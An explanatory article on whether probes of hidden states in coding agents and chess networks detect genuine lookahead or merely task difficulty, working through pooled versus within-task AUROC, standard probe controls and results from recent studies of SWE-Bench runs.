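# Telling lookahead from task difficulty in probes that predict an agent's future

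## What a probe that predicts the future may be reading

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a neural network's internal activity. Early probes predicted facts about the present, such as the object in a picture or the part of speech of a word. Researchers now also train probes to predict future facts, such as whether a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs tests over many steps) will solve its task, or which move will be best for a chess network two turns from now. If such a probe does well, the network may be representing a future and acting on it. But a probe can also score well without any planning in the network, because some tasks fail nearly every time and some chess positions have one natural continuation, and the probe can pick up signs of either.

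Which explanation is correct matters in practice, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. If a probe detects that this attempt is heading for failure, an operator has a reason to stop it. If the probe detects only that the task is hard, it can help the operator allocate computing time but gives no reason to stop one attempt rather than another.

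### Hidden states and linear probes

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps such a list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text and updates it at each layer. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state or, in a transformer, the residual stream. Laguna-XS.2, an open language model that can run as a coding agent, has 40 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. The individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning.

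The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = sigmoid(a · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, a is the list of weights, b is the constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a and b on labelled examples while the network stays fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on examples not used in training.

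Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They pointed out that no layer can add information about the answer that the input lacked, because each layer computes from the one before it. But a layer can change the form of the information, which affects how well a linear probe can predict the answer. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, a linear probe on the raw pixels got 99 per cent of the test pictures wrong, while one after the last block of layers got 31 per cent wrong.

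A good probe score therefore shows that a weighted sum can extract a fact from the hidden state, but not how the fact got there. The network may have worked it out, or it may have been easy to read off the input. For this reason, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning until we know how well simple features of the input predict the same target.

### Outcomes and actions

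Probes that predict an agent's future come in two kinds, and the accuracy of each has a different alternative explanation. An outcome probe predicts success or failure, and the alternative explanation for its accuracy is the difficulty confound. Agents fail far more often on some tasks than on others, so a probe that recognises hard tasks will rate failed attempts as more likely to fail than successful ones, even with no information about how the present attempt is going. Careful researchers keep all attempts at a task on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the probe cannot memorise which tasks agents fail. This precaution is sound, but it doesn't rule out the difficulty confound, because signs of difficulty carry over from the training tasks to new ones.

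An action probe predicts a specific future move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained one on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network finds a single best line. Difficulty cannot easily explain this accuracy, because an estimate of how hard a position is does not identify a square on the board. The alternative explanation is that the probe is reading a surface cue, some feature of the present position that makes a certain move likely.

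The same chess puzzles contain a good example of a surface cue. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first player just moved to, because the first move is so often a sacrifice that the opponent captures. A probe that predicts the square of the reply could therefore be right most of the time by naming the square of the first move. The 92 per cent figure is for the move after the reply, where this shortcut is not available in so simple a form. Before Jenner and colleagues filtered the puzzles for difficulty, the share was 47 per cent, so the filtering that made lookahead more likely also made this cue much stronger.

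### How pooled AUROC mixes two comparisons

Studies of outcome probes mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failed runs that are flagged against the share of successful runs that are flagged, as the alarm threshold varies. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk of failure than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Using the overall failure rate alone can raise a predictor's accuracy but not its AUROC. If four runs in five fail, a predictor that always forecasts failure is right 80 per cent of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

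The AUROC depends on which pairs are counted. Pooled AUROC uses pairs drawn from the combined runs of many tasks. Within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the same model succeeded once and failed once at the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how much the two can differ, using a pair of programming tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easier task nine times and the harder one once. A run-blind predictor, which has access to the task but to nothing of the current attempt, gives every run the failure rate of its task, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

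| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| harder task | easier task | 9 × 9 = 81 | right |
| easier task | harder task | 1 × 1 = 1 | wrong |
| easier task | easier task | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie |
| harder task | harder task | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90, which would be a good result for many published failure predictors. Within each task, every pair is tied, so the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.50.

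The general rule follows from sorting the pairs in this way. Suppose task i has Fᵢ failed and Sᵢ successful runs. It contributes Fᵢ × Sᵢ same-task pairs, while the whole collection contains ΣFᵢ × ΣSᵢ pairs. Call the share of same-task pairs w:

w = Σ(Fᵢ × Sᵢ) / (ΣFᵢ × ΣSᵢ)

AUROC is an average over pairs, and an average over two groups is the weighted average of the groups' own averages. Hence

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task

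In the Django example, w is 18/100 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same split for language models that solve mathematics problems and draws two consequences. First, any score that depends on the task alone is constant within a task, so all within-task comparisons are ties and the within-task AUROC is 0.5, however well the score measures difficulty. Second, if the model attempts each task once, every task has either no failures or no successes, so every product Fᵢ × Sᵢ is zero, and so is w. A pooled AUROC from such a dataset compares only attempts at different tasks, so it cannot show by itself that the probe has picked up anything about the attempt.

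Repeating the attempts does not cure the pooled figure either. When all of N tasks have the same number of attempts, w can be at most 1/N, which it reaches if all the tasks fail equally often. For 500 tasks that is 0.002, and in one collection of that size Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured 0.00068. Imagine a predictor whose cross-task rankings stay as they are while its within-task AUROC rises from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0. With two Django tasks the pooled figure would go from 0.90 to 0.99. With 500 tasks it would rise by no more than 0.001. (A real signal about the attempt would normally improve some cross-task rankings too, so a high pooled AUROC is no evidence against such a signal. It is simply compatible with both explanations.)

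The failure rates of 0.1 and 0.9 above include the outcome of the run being scored, which gives the run-blind baseline a little information it should not have. Scoring each run by the other attempts at its task removes that information but, as Bulut shows, biases the baseline in the opposite direction. In the easier Django task, a successful run has eight successes among the nine other runs, while the failed run has nine, so the failed run appears safer. The same happens in every task with mixed results, which makes the within-task AUROC 0 for purely arithmetical reasons. In the example, the pooled AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.81. The right reference for a predictor with no information about the attempt is still a within-task AUROC of 0.5.

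Within-task AUROC measures only how well a probe distinguishes between attempts at the same task, so it would miss a plan that the model formed from the prompt and followed in every attempt. Before the model generates its first token, all its attempts at a task share the same prompt and therefore the same hidden state, so any probe at that point must score 0.5. A within-task AUROC well above 0.5 is good evidence of information about the particular run, but a value near 0.5 does not prove that the network represents nothing about the future.

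### What the usual controls test

Most of the standard controls for probes grew out of research on grammar in language models. They mainly address a different concern, that the probe itself has learned the task, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network has.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the same probe and score it again. A result clearly above chance would point to a leak between training and test data, or to a probe that can reach its score by fitting noise. But shuffling across the whole dataset breaks the link between outcomes and tasks as well as between outcomes and attempts, so this control can't distinguish a probe that measures difficulty from one that measures a plan. Both fall to 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that shuffled labels and random noise both scored near chance, as expected, for hidden-state probes whose average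 within-task AUROC was only about 0.51. They also shuffled outcomes within each task, which keeps its numbers of failures and successes the same. This preserves differences in difficulty, so any improvement from using the real labels must come from information about the individual run.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe could achieve by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags, but only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on this control task is the probe's selectivity. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones. A probe with one additional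 layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The two probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have memorised nearly all of them. This risk of memorisation is a main reason researchers prefer linear probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the answer to doubts about probe capacity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks look little like natural language and reward pure memorisation, because they give a word like "love" a single fixed tag when in real use it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Outcome probes face a more basic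 problem. Task difficulty may be a real property that the hidden state contains in an accessible form, in which case a linear probe with excellent selectivity can extract it without memorising anything.

A third control trains the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are still random. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that such copies came within 3 and 8 percentage points of the best trained model on two kinds of grammatical tagging. Random layers still carry information about the words, so a probe with plenty of labelled data can memorise which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1 per cent, the untrained network fell behind all the trained ones.

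Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy comes closer to the problem, since the untrained copy also passes along crude cues such as particular words in the input. If a probe on the untrained copy predicts just as well, there is little reason to think the trained network has a plan. But a better prediction from the trained network does not show that it has one. Training on text can give a network a much better representation of task difficulty than random weights provide, and that alone would let a probe predict better.

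A control can be adapted to a particular confound, as Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took hidden states from a model's written step-by-step reasoning and inserted each into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled a state "recovering" if the answer was then correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, their linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks. But states from early positions in the reasoning recover the answer more often than states from late ones, so a probe might be inferring the position and predicting its success rate. To test this, they shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, and retrained the probes. The retrained probes averaged 0.55, so position alone had some predictive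 value, which an ordinary shuffle would have hidden, but far too little to explain the 0.84.

Even this control rules out only the confound it targets. A probe that recognises easy questions could still pass it, because the shuffle randomises which questions are labelled as recovering, so the probe would beat chance only on the real labels. Ruling this out would require comparing recovering and failed states within the same question, just as the Django example calls for comparison within a task.

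### Four questions for each case

A claim that a network looks ahead has to survive several separate objections, and few experiments address all of them. Four questions make it possible to compare experiments as different as a coding agent's run and a game of chess:

1. Does the probe's score exceed what the input alone gives away?
2. Does the probe separate successful from failed attempts at the same task?
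3. Does altering the represented future alter the behaviour?
4. Does the behaviour follow the consequences of the moves, or a stored pattern?

To measure how well simple features of the input predict the future, a researcher trains a second predictor on a declared set of them, such as the length of the text or the material on the board, and treats its score as a floor. This works for both outcome and action probes, but it only tests the features someone thought to include. A probe that beats a floor built from text length is using more than text length, but it may still rely on other simple features. Comparing attempts at the same task is stricter in this respect, because it holds every feature of the task constant, including those nobody has thought of. But it requires many attempts with mixed results, and it applies more naturally to outcomes than to moves.

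Neither comparison shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the network learn separately, and a property may be present in the hidden states without affecting the network's output. The experiments he reviews give mixed results. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a grammatical property never varied, which made it useless for the models' task, yet probes could still recover it. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property from hidden states does not necessarily hurt performance much, even when probes detect that property well. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states and improved its results on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Establishing whether a represented future has any effect therefore requires intervening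 in each case, for example with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a slightly different input.

Even if suppressing a represented future move changes the present one, the network might have learned the two moves as a unit. Human players know many combinations by sight, and Jenner and colleagues name the knight fork as something a network could favour for its geometry, without calculating what comes after. Lookahead in the full sense requires that represented moves or their consequences help to choose the present move. Testing for it therefore requires positions where a familiar pattern favours one move and the actual consequences favour another. A network might also look ahead without its final choice reflecting this. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors in a chess network can override its lookahead.

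Game-playing networks can also require a different method. Leela's policy network, the part that Jenner and colleagues studied, makes one pass through its layers for each position and returns the same move probabilities every time. If it always plays its first choice, ten attempts at a puzzle all have the same result. Each puzzle then has only successes or only failures, so w is zero and there is no within-task AUROC to compute. Studies of such players have to rely on floors from the visible position and on interventions. Determinism makes interventions easier to interpret. Mehrafarin and Konstas had their language models always choose the most probable next token so that any change in the answer must come from the hidden state they replaced.

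## Coding agents: a probe that forecasts test results 25 steps ahead

A coding agent, unlike Leela's policy network, takes a different course each time it attempts a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents repeatedly on the same 500 programming tasks and found that two attempts typically diverge within the first 1 per cent of their text. In one case, two attempts by the same model had identical reasoning for 93 tokens before one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. Only the attempt that searched the directory solved the task. Each attempt therefore has its own future, which the model's hidden states might predict.

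Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of coding agents in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They report that the probes can predict up to about 25 steps ahead whether the agent's program will pass its tests, before the agent has written the relevant edits. They call this the agent's latent programming horizon.

### How each step gets its label

The study used two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both worked through mini-swe-agent, a simple program that runs the model's commands and returns the output. Each run was limited to 100 steps. The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-Bench-Verified contains 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects, and SWE-Bench-Pro contains harder tasks from a wider range of projects, in several programming languages. To solve a task, an agent must change the code so that certain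 failing tests pass, without breaking tests that already passed. Together, the two models produced 22,714 runs.

Silva and colleagues recorded four properties of the program as the agent rewrote it: whether the code parses (well-formedness), whether it passes its whole test suite (full correctness), whether fewer tests fail (partial correctness), and whether the agent has broken something that used to work (regression).

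Most steps don't change the program, because the agent is reading files or running tests, so each step takes its label from the latest edit. Suppose an agent's first edit, at step 12, leaves a test failing, and after its second, at step 30, every test passes. Steps 12 to 29 are then labeled incorrect, and step 30 onwards correct. A probe with a horizon of k steps uses the hidden state at step s to predict the label of step s + k. At step 20, a probe with a horizon of 5 should predict "incorrect", which is also the current label. A probe with a horizon of 10 should predict "correct", although the agent hasn't written the second edit yet.

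### Results for present and future programs

With k = 0, the probe predicts a property of the current program. These are the AUROC values at the best of the five layers that Silva and colleagues tested:

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
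| Regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The probe predicts well-formedness poorly on Verified, probably because nearly all the programs there parse and it has few failures to learn from. Correctness is easiest to predict from the middle layers. For Laguna on Verified, the AUROC for full correctness is 0.59 at the first layer, 0.73 at the 21st and 0.65 at the last.

The horizon experiment varies k from 0 to 50. For full correctness on Laguna, the best layer starts at about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro. These figures differ from those in the table because the experiment uses a different selection of steps. Both curves fall steeply to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, then flatten, reaching about 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. Qwen's curves have a similar shape on both benchmarks.

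Silva and colleagues present this as the same kind of ability that others have found in a chess network that represents future moves and in an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, whose planned moves a probe can read about 50 steps ahead. But those studies used action probes, whereas this one predicts whether a program will pass, so it has to distinguish lookahead from task difficulty.

### What the controls rule out

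When retrained on shuffled labels, the probes for the current program scored between 0.500 and 0.507, so the original probes were not fitting noise. They could still have been detecting task difficulty. Silva and colleagues also split the data by task, which prevents memorisation but doesn't rule out this explanation. Verified has only 12 projects, so a new task will usually come from a project in the training data, and agents may do better on some projects than on others.

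Task difficulty is predictable enough to matter here. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used the issue, the repository, the tests and the reference solution to predict which agents would solve which unseen tasks before any agent had started. Their AUROC was 0.84 on Verified and 0.76 on Pro. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Laguna, because they pool many agents, some of which are better than others. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows how much differences between agents can contribute. Across its 17 benchmarks, a predictor that treats every task as equally hard still reaches 0.715. A fairer comparison for Ge and colleagues' results is a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate, which scored 0.72 on Verified and 0.66 on Pro in their data. Information about the task added 0.12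 and 0.11 to those scores.

Silva and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on one benchmark work on the other. For full correctness, Qwen's probe scored 0.77 on Pro after training on Verified, compared with 0.83 after training on Pro itself. When trained on Pro and tested on Verified, it scored 0.78. Laguna's probes scored 0.65 and 0.67 in the same transfer tests, down from 0.73, so the probes for both models still work on a new benchmark and don't depend entirely on the peculiarities of the one they were trained on.

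But signs of difficulty also transfer between benchmarks. When Ge and colleagues trained on three other benchmarks and tested on Pro, their best predictor reached 0.70, against a baseline of 0.57. Krsteski and Meyer found weaker transfer, with the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty falling from 0.40 to 0.23 on benchmarks absent from training. Qwen's probes kept most of their advantage over chance, so they probably detect more than difficulty. However, the transfer test covered only predictions about the current program, so it provides no direct evidence about forecasts of later steps.

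None of these controls shows that the agent uses the information. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this under the heading "Decodability is not causality". They leave it to future work to test this by steering the hidden states along the probe's direction and checking whether the agent's edits change.

### Difficulty and the plateau

The analysis in the rest of this section goes beyond what Silva and colleagues report. Two ordinary facts about coding runs suggest that a probe could come close to producing their curves without access to a plan.

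The first is that difficulty stays the same throughout a run, so a forecast based on it need not get worse between 25 and 50 steps ahead. A forecast based on the agent's intentions should get worse with distance, because the agent will see more test results and have more chances to change course. The plateau fits the difficulty explanation better.

Task difficulty also determines many outcomes. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran their strongest agent five times on each task, all five attempts succeeded on 49 per cent of tasks and all five failed on 24 per cent, so for nearly three-quarters of tasks an observer could have predicted the result of every attempt from the task alone. The level of the plateau on Pro is also unremarkable, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached pooled AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62 on two other collections of coding runs from the text of the issue and the name of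 the repository.

On Verified the plateau is only 0.52, which is low even for a probe of difficulty. This may be due to how the runs were selected. To test every horizon up to 50 on the same hidden states, Silva and colleagues had to drop any step with fewer than 50 steps after it. This removes all the shorter runs and keeps 40 to 60 per cent of the total. A run of 60 steps contributes only its first ten or so, and because runs are limited to 100 steps, none contributes steps from its second half. The curves therefore describe the early part of long runs. If those runs are mostly at hard tasks, the tasks differ less in difficulty, which makes them harder for a probe to tell apart.

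### An unchanged program and the decay

Difficulty cannot explain why the curves start high and fall. The other ordinary fact, that agents edit rarely, could explain it. The median run contains two edits, so the label k steps ahead is often the same as the current one. In the example above, the program's label at step 12 is still its label at step 29. A probe that reads only the current program would therefore predict the future label fairly well at short range and less well at long range, as edits intervene.

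How well it would do can be calculated. Take all the steps whose program will pass k steps later, and let u be the share whose program already passes. Let v be the same share among steps whose program will fail k steps later. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of A₀ for the current label and no other information about the future. Now draw one step of each kind, and ask how often the probe ranks the future pass higher:

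- With probability u(1 − v), only the future pass is passing now, and the ranking is right with probability A₀.
- With probability (1 − u)v, only the future failure is passing now, and the ranking is right with probability 1 − A₀.
- Otherwise both have the same current label, and the ranking is right half the time.

Adding these up gives the AUROC at horizon k:

Aₖ = 0.5 + (u − v)(A₀ − 0.5)

The probe's advantage over chance shrinks by the factor u − v, which is 1 if the label never changes and 0 if the present label has no bearing on the future one. Working backwards from the published curves gives the value of u − v at which persistence alone would account for each score:

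| Benchmark | Steps ahead | AUROC of the probe | u − v needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 25 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Verified | 50 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Pro | 25 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Pro | 50 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

If agents seldom break a passing program, v is close to zero, and the requirement for Verified is only that about one in five of the programs that will pass in 25 steps already pass. Agents do sometimes break working code. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs on Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent wrote something close to the reference solution and later overwrote or corrupted it. The earlier version was identical to the reference in only 5 of those runs. A correct program need not match the reference, so more than 5 runs may have broken a correct program, but there is no evidence here that this happens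 often enough to make v large.

Persistence alone is a less convincing explanation for Pro. For it to account for the result, nearly half of the programs that will pass in 25 steps would have to pass already, when the agent still has at least 50 steps to go. The agent can't see the tests that decide the outcome, so it may well continue after it has succeeded, but that is a lot of early success for long runs on a hard benchmark. Difficulty, lookahead or both would have to contribute too.

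### What still favours a horizon, and how to test it

The decay is the best evidence that Silva and colleagues have. They use the same hidden states for every horizon, so the decay cannot come from a change in which runs are included. Task difficulty alone cannot explain it either. Every program starts out failing, and easy tasks separate from hard ones only with time, so difficulty should predict late labels at least as well as early ones. The probes must therefore detect something tied to the current point in the run, which could be an edit the agent is preparing or the state of the code. The decay also appears when the horizon stops at 15 steps, a test that keeps 90 to 99 per cent of runs, so at short range it is not limited to long runs.

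A few baselines would help a lot in deciding between these explanations. One predicts that the current label will stay the same. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (u − v)/2, so if persistence explains the whole curve, it should score about 0.59 on Verified and 0.73 on Pro at 25 steps, well above the probes. A stricter version compares only steps at which the program currently fails. The baseline then gives every step the same prediction, so a probe that still identifies the programs about to be repaired must be using information other than the current result.

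That something could again be difficulty, so the comparison should include the agent's success rate on its other attempts at the task. This rate can be calculated because each model made ten attempts at every task in Verified. Another baseline would use the name of the repository and the length of the run so far. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the hidden states of these two models encode both almost perfectly, so any probe trained on those states could use them. The most demanding test would combine the restrictions by comparing only attempts at the same task whose programs all currently fail, and checking whether the probe gives higher scores to the attempts whose programs the agent is about to fix.

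## Coding agents: comparing attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues have made part of this comparison. They used the ten attempts per task that Silva, Tu and Monperrus had recorded for Laguna and Qwen on SWE-Bench-Verified, and tested whether a probe on early hidden states can predict which attempts at the same task will succeed. It mostly can't, although the same hidden states contain a great deal of information about the task.

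### A predictor that knows only the difficulty

They also tested other kinds of predictor on three larger public collections of repeated attempts. Two contain coding runs, and the third, LiveClawBench, covers assistant tasks in ten domains.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Tasks with mixed results | Same-task share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
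| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Laguna on Verified | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Qwen on Verified | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 34.8% | not reported |

A task has mixed results if the same model solved it in some attempts and failed it in others. Same-task pairs come only from these tasks and make up less than 0.07 per cent of all pairs.

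A difficulty oracle is the run-blind predictor from the Django example, applied to a whole collection. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, but its within-task AUROC was 0.500 on both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on the first five turns of the SWE-agent runs, where a turn is one message from the model, including any command in it. The predictor could use the text, message lengths, error messages and repeated commands. Its AUROC was 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks.

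On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only a task's domain and the difficulty tier assigned by the benchmark's designers had a pooled AUROC of 0.826. The predictors that used the run itself reached at most 0.752. The first predictor therefore ranks higher by pooled AUROC, even though it cannot distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

### Estimating difficulty before the run

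A difficulty oracle needs a record of other attempts at the task, but difficulty can also be predicted without that record. Ge and colleagues' predictor reached 0.84 on Verified before any agent had started, and still reached 0.79 when it used only the text of the issue.

Krsteski and Meyer define difficulty with a model from educational testing, in which the chance that agent a solves task t is

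P(success) = sigmoid(θₐ − βₜ)

Here θₐ is the agent's ability and βₜ the task's difficulty, both estimated from results. To predict βₜ without running an agent, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about each task in writing, then measured how uncertain smaller open models were about each successive token of that reasoning. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.09 using the length of the task text, 0.19 using one model's uncertainty and 0.40 using all their features. AUROC is again a poor guide, since giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty reaches 0.806 even though it cannot rank tasks within a benchmark.

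Hidden states contain estimates of this kind too. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted a language model's success from its hidden states before it generated anything. At that point a probe can detect only what all attempts at a task have in common.

The same tasks also tend to be hard for different models. Success rates per task for Laguna and Qwen have a correlation of 0.86. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, scored runs by seven models on Verified using only the share of 16 other models that had failed the task. This score had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.62 to 0.63 for predictors that used the first 20 steps of the run. Adding a predictor based on the run to the combination of difficulty score and model name lowered the AUROC by about 0.001.

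### Hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns

Predictors based on text could miss information that the model represents internally, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested the hidden states. They cut each Laguna and Qwen run after the model's first, third, fifth and tenth turns and fed the recorded tokens back through the model to recover its hidden states. They used the hidden state of the last token the model had written, a list of 2,048 numbers, at each of layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. For each turn and layer, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the run would eventually fail, again keeping training and test tasks separate, and scored it on pairs of attempts at the same task.

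The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for the number of tests, only one combination was significantly above chance, a Qwen combination with an AUROC of 0.551.

By contrast, linear probes on the same hidden states identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in run length. For Laguna, a baseline with just three features (the position of the last token, its logarithm and the number of turns) had a higher pooled AUROC than the best hidden-state probe, by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten.

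Within tasks, the same baseline scored only 0.502 to 0.503. Runs cut after the same turn have the same number of turns, so the baseline effectively measures the amount of text so far. After one turn, much of that text is the task description, which is identical in every attempt.

A score near chance could also mean that the test doesn't work. As a positive control, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave the probes a feature that encoded the outcome, and the AUROC rose to 1.000. Random noise and shuffled labels scored near chance. Together, these results show that the method can detect an obvious signal and doesn't produce a false one, but they don't show how strong a signal must be for the method to detect it.

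That depends on the number of mixed tasks. For a task with P failed and N successful attempts, chance alone gives the within-task AUROC a standard deviation of

√((P + N + 1) / (12 × P × N))

With five of each this is 0.19, so a single task says very little. Averaging over 142 such tasks, the number of mixed tasks in the Laguna test, brings it down to 0.016. The standard error that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured was 0.0193, slightly higher because many tasks split less evenly. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the effect must be 2.80 standard errors from chance, which gives

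0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554

If the correction for multiple tests covers all 16 combinations of turn and layer, the effect needed to pass rises to about 0.57. A strong early signal in Laguna's hidden states is therefore unlikely, but the test could easily miss a true value of 0.53.

### How a checkpoint can leak the ending

Cutting runs after a fixed number of turns avoids using information available only at the end of a run, a mistake that has inflated other results. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho and colleagues (2026) reduced each run to a path through a few states, such as searching, editing and submitting, and predicted failure from that path. Their pooled AUROC on complete SWE-agent runs was 0.799, but the most important feature was whether the agent reached the submit state, which an operator learns only at the end.

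For earlier predictions, they cut each run at a fraction of its final length. At the 25 per cent checkpoint, a run that will last 20 turns is cut after 5, and one that will last 80 turns is cut after 20. The number of turns so far can therefore be used to infer the run's final length, which would be unknown while the run was still going. Failed and successful runs tend to differ in length, so a predictor that can count turns has information about the outcome that it shouldn't have.

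Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method and measured how much it benefited from leaked information about a run's final length. The AUROC was 0.630 at the 25 per cent checkpoint, but 0.566 when they cut the runs at a fixed turn, which gave the predictor about as many turns on average. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. After a single turn, the rebuilt predictor's within-task AUROC was 0.507.

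### Later turns and weaker models

Information about the individual run appears mostly later in the run. Among the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of predictors that read the run rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same runs at every checkpoint, so the rise does not come from short runs dropping out. Training a predictor on same-task pairs helped only a little, giving 0.547 after five turns. For the Laguna and Qwen runs, predictors based on observable behaviour stayed near chance at the early checkpoints and reached 0.656 only on complete runs.

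Persistent errors could explain the delay. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks, an agent's next step is wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. If many failures begin with an error partway through, there may be little sign of them until that error occurs and many signs afterwards. Agents that research questions over many steps show a similar pattern. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), measures of the model's uncertainty had limited use for predicting failure early and clearly separated failures from successes only near the end.

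The signal is also stronger in weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. These figures are rough because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. In the much larger SWE-agent collection, the within-task AUROC after ten turns was also higher for the weaker model, at 0.636 for Llama-3 8B and 0.569 for the 405B version. On SWE-rebench, where the agent was a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth.

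Attempts at the same task can end differently, despite the low scores. Shi and Assunção examined two Llama models that had each attempted 522 issues at least four times. They attributed 53 per cent of the variation in outcomes to the difficulty of the issue and 42 per cent to differences between runs. A run-level predictor therefore has plenty of variation to explain, though some of it may depend on chance events late in the run that could not be predicted from any early hidden state.

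### Studies that report early warnings

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct contrast. It reports that linear probes on hidden states can predict an agent's failure from the first round of interaction. The study tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In TextCraft, the first-round probes reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two of the models. Stopping the runs that the probes flagged cut the amount of generated text by up to 60 per cent while keeping about 90 per cent of the successful runs.

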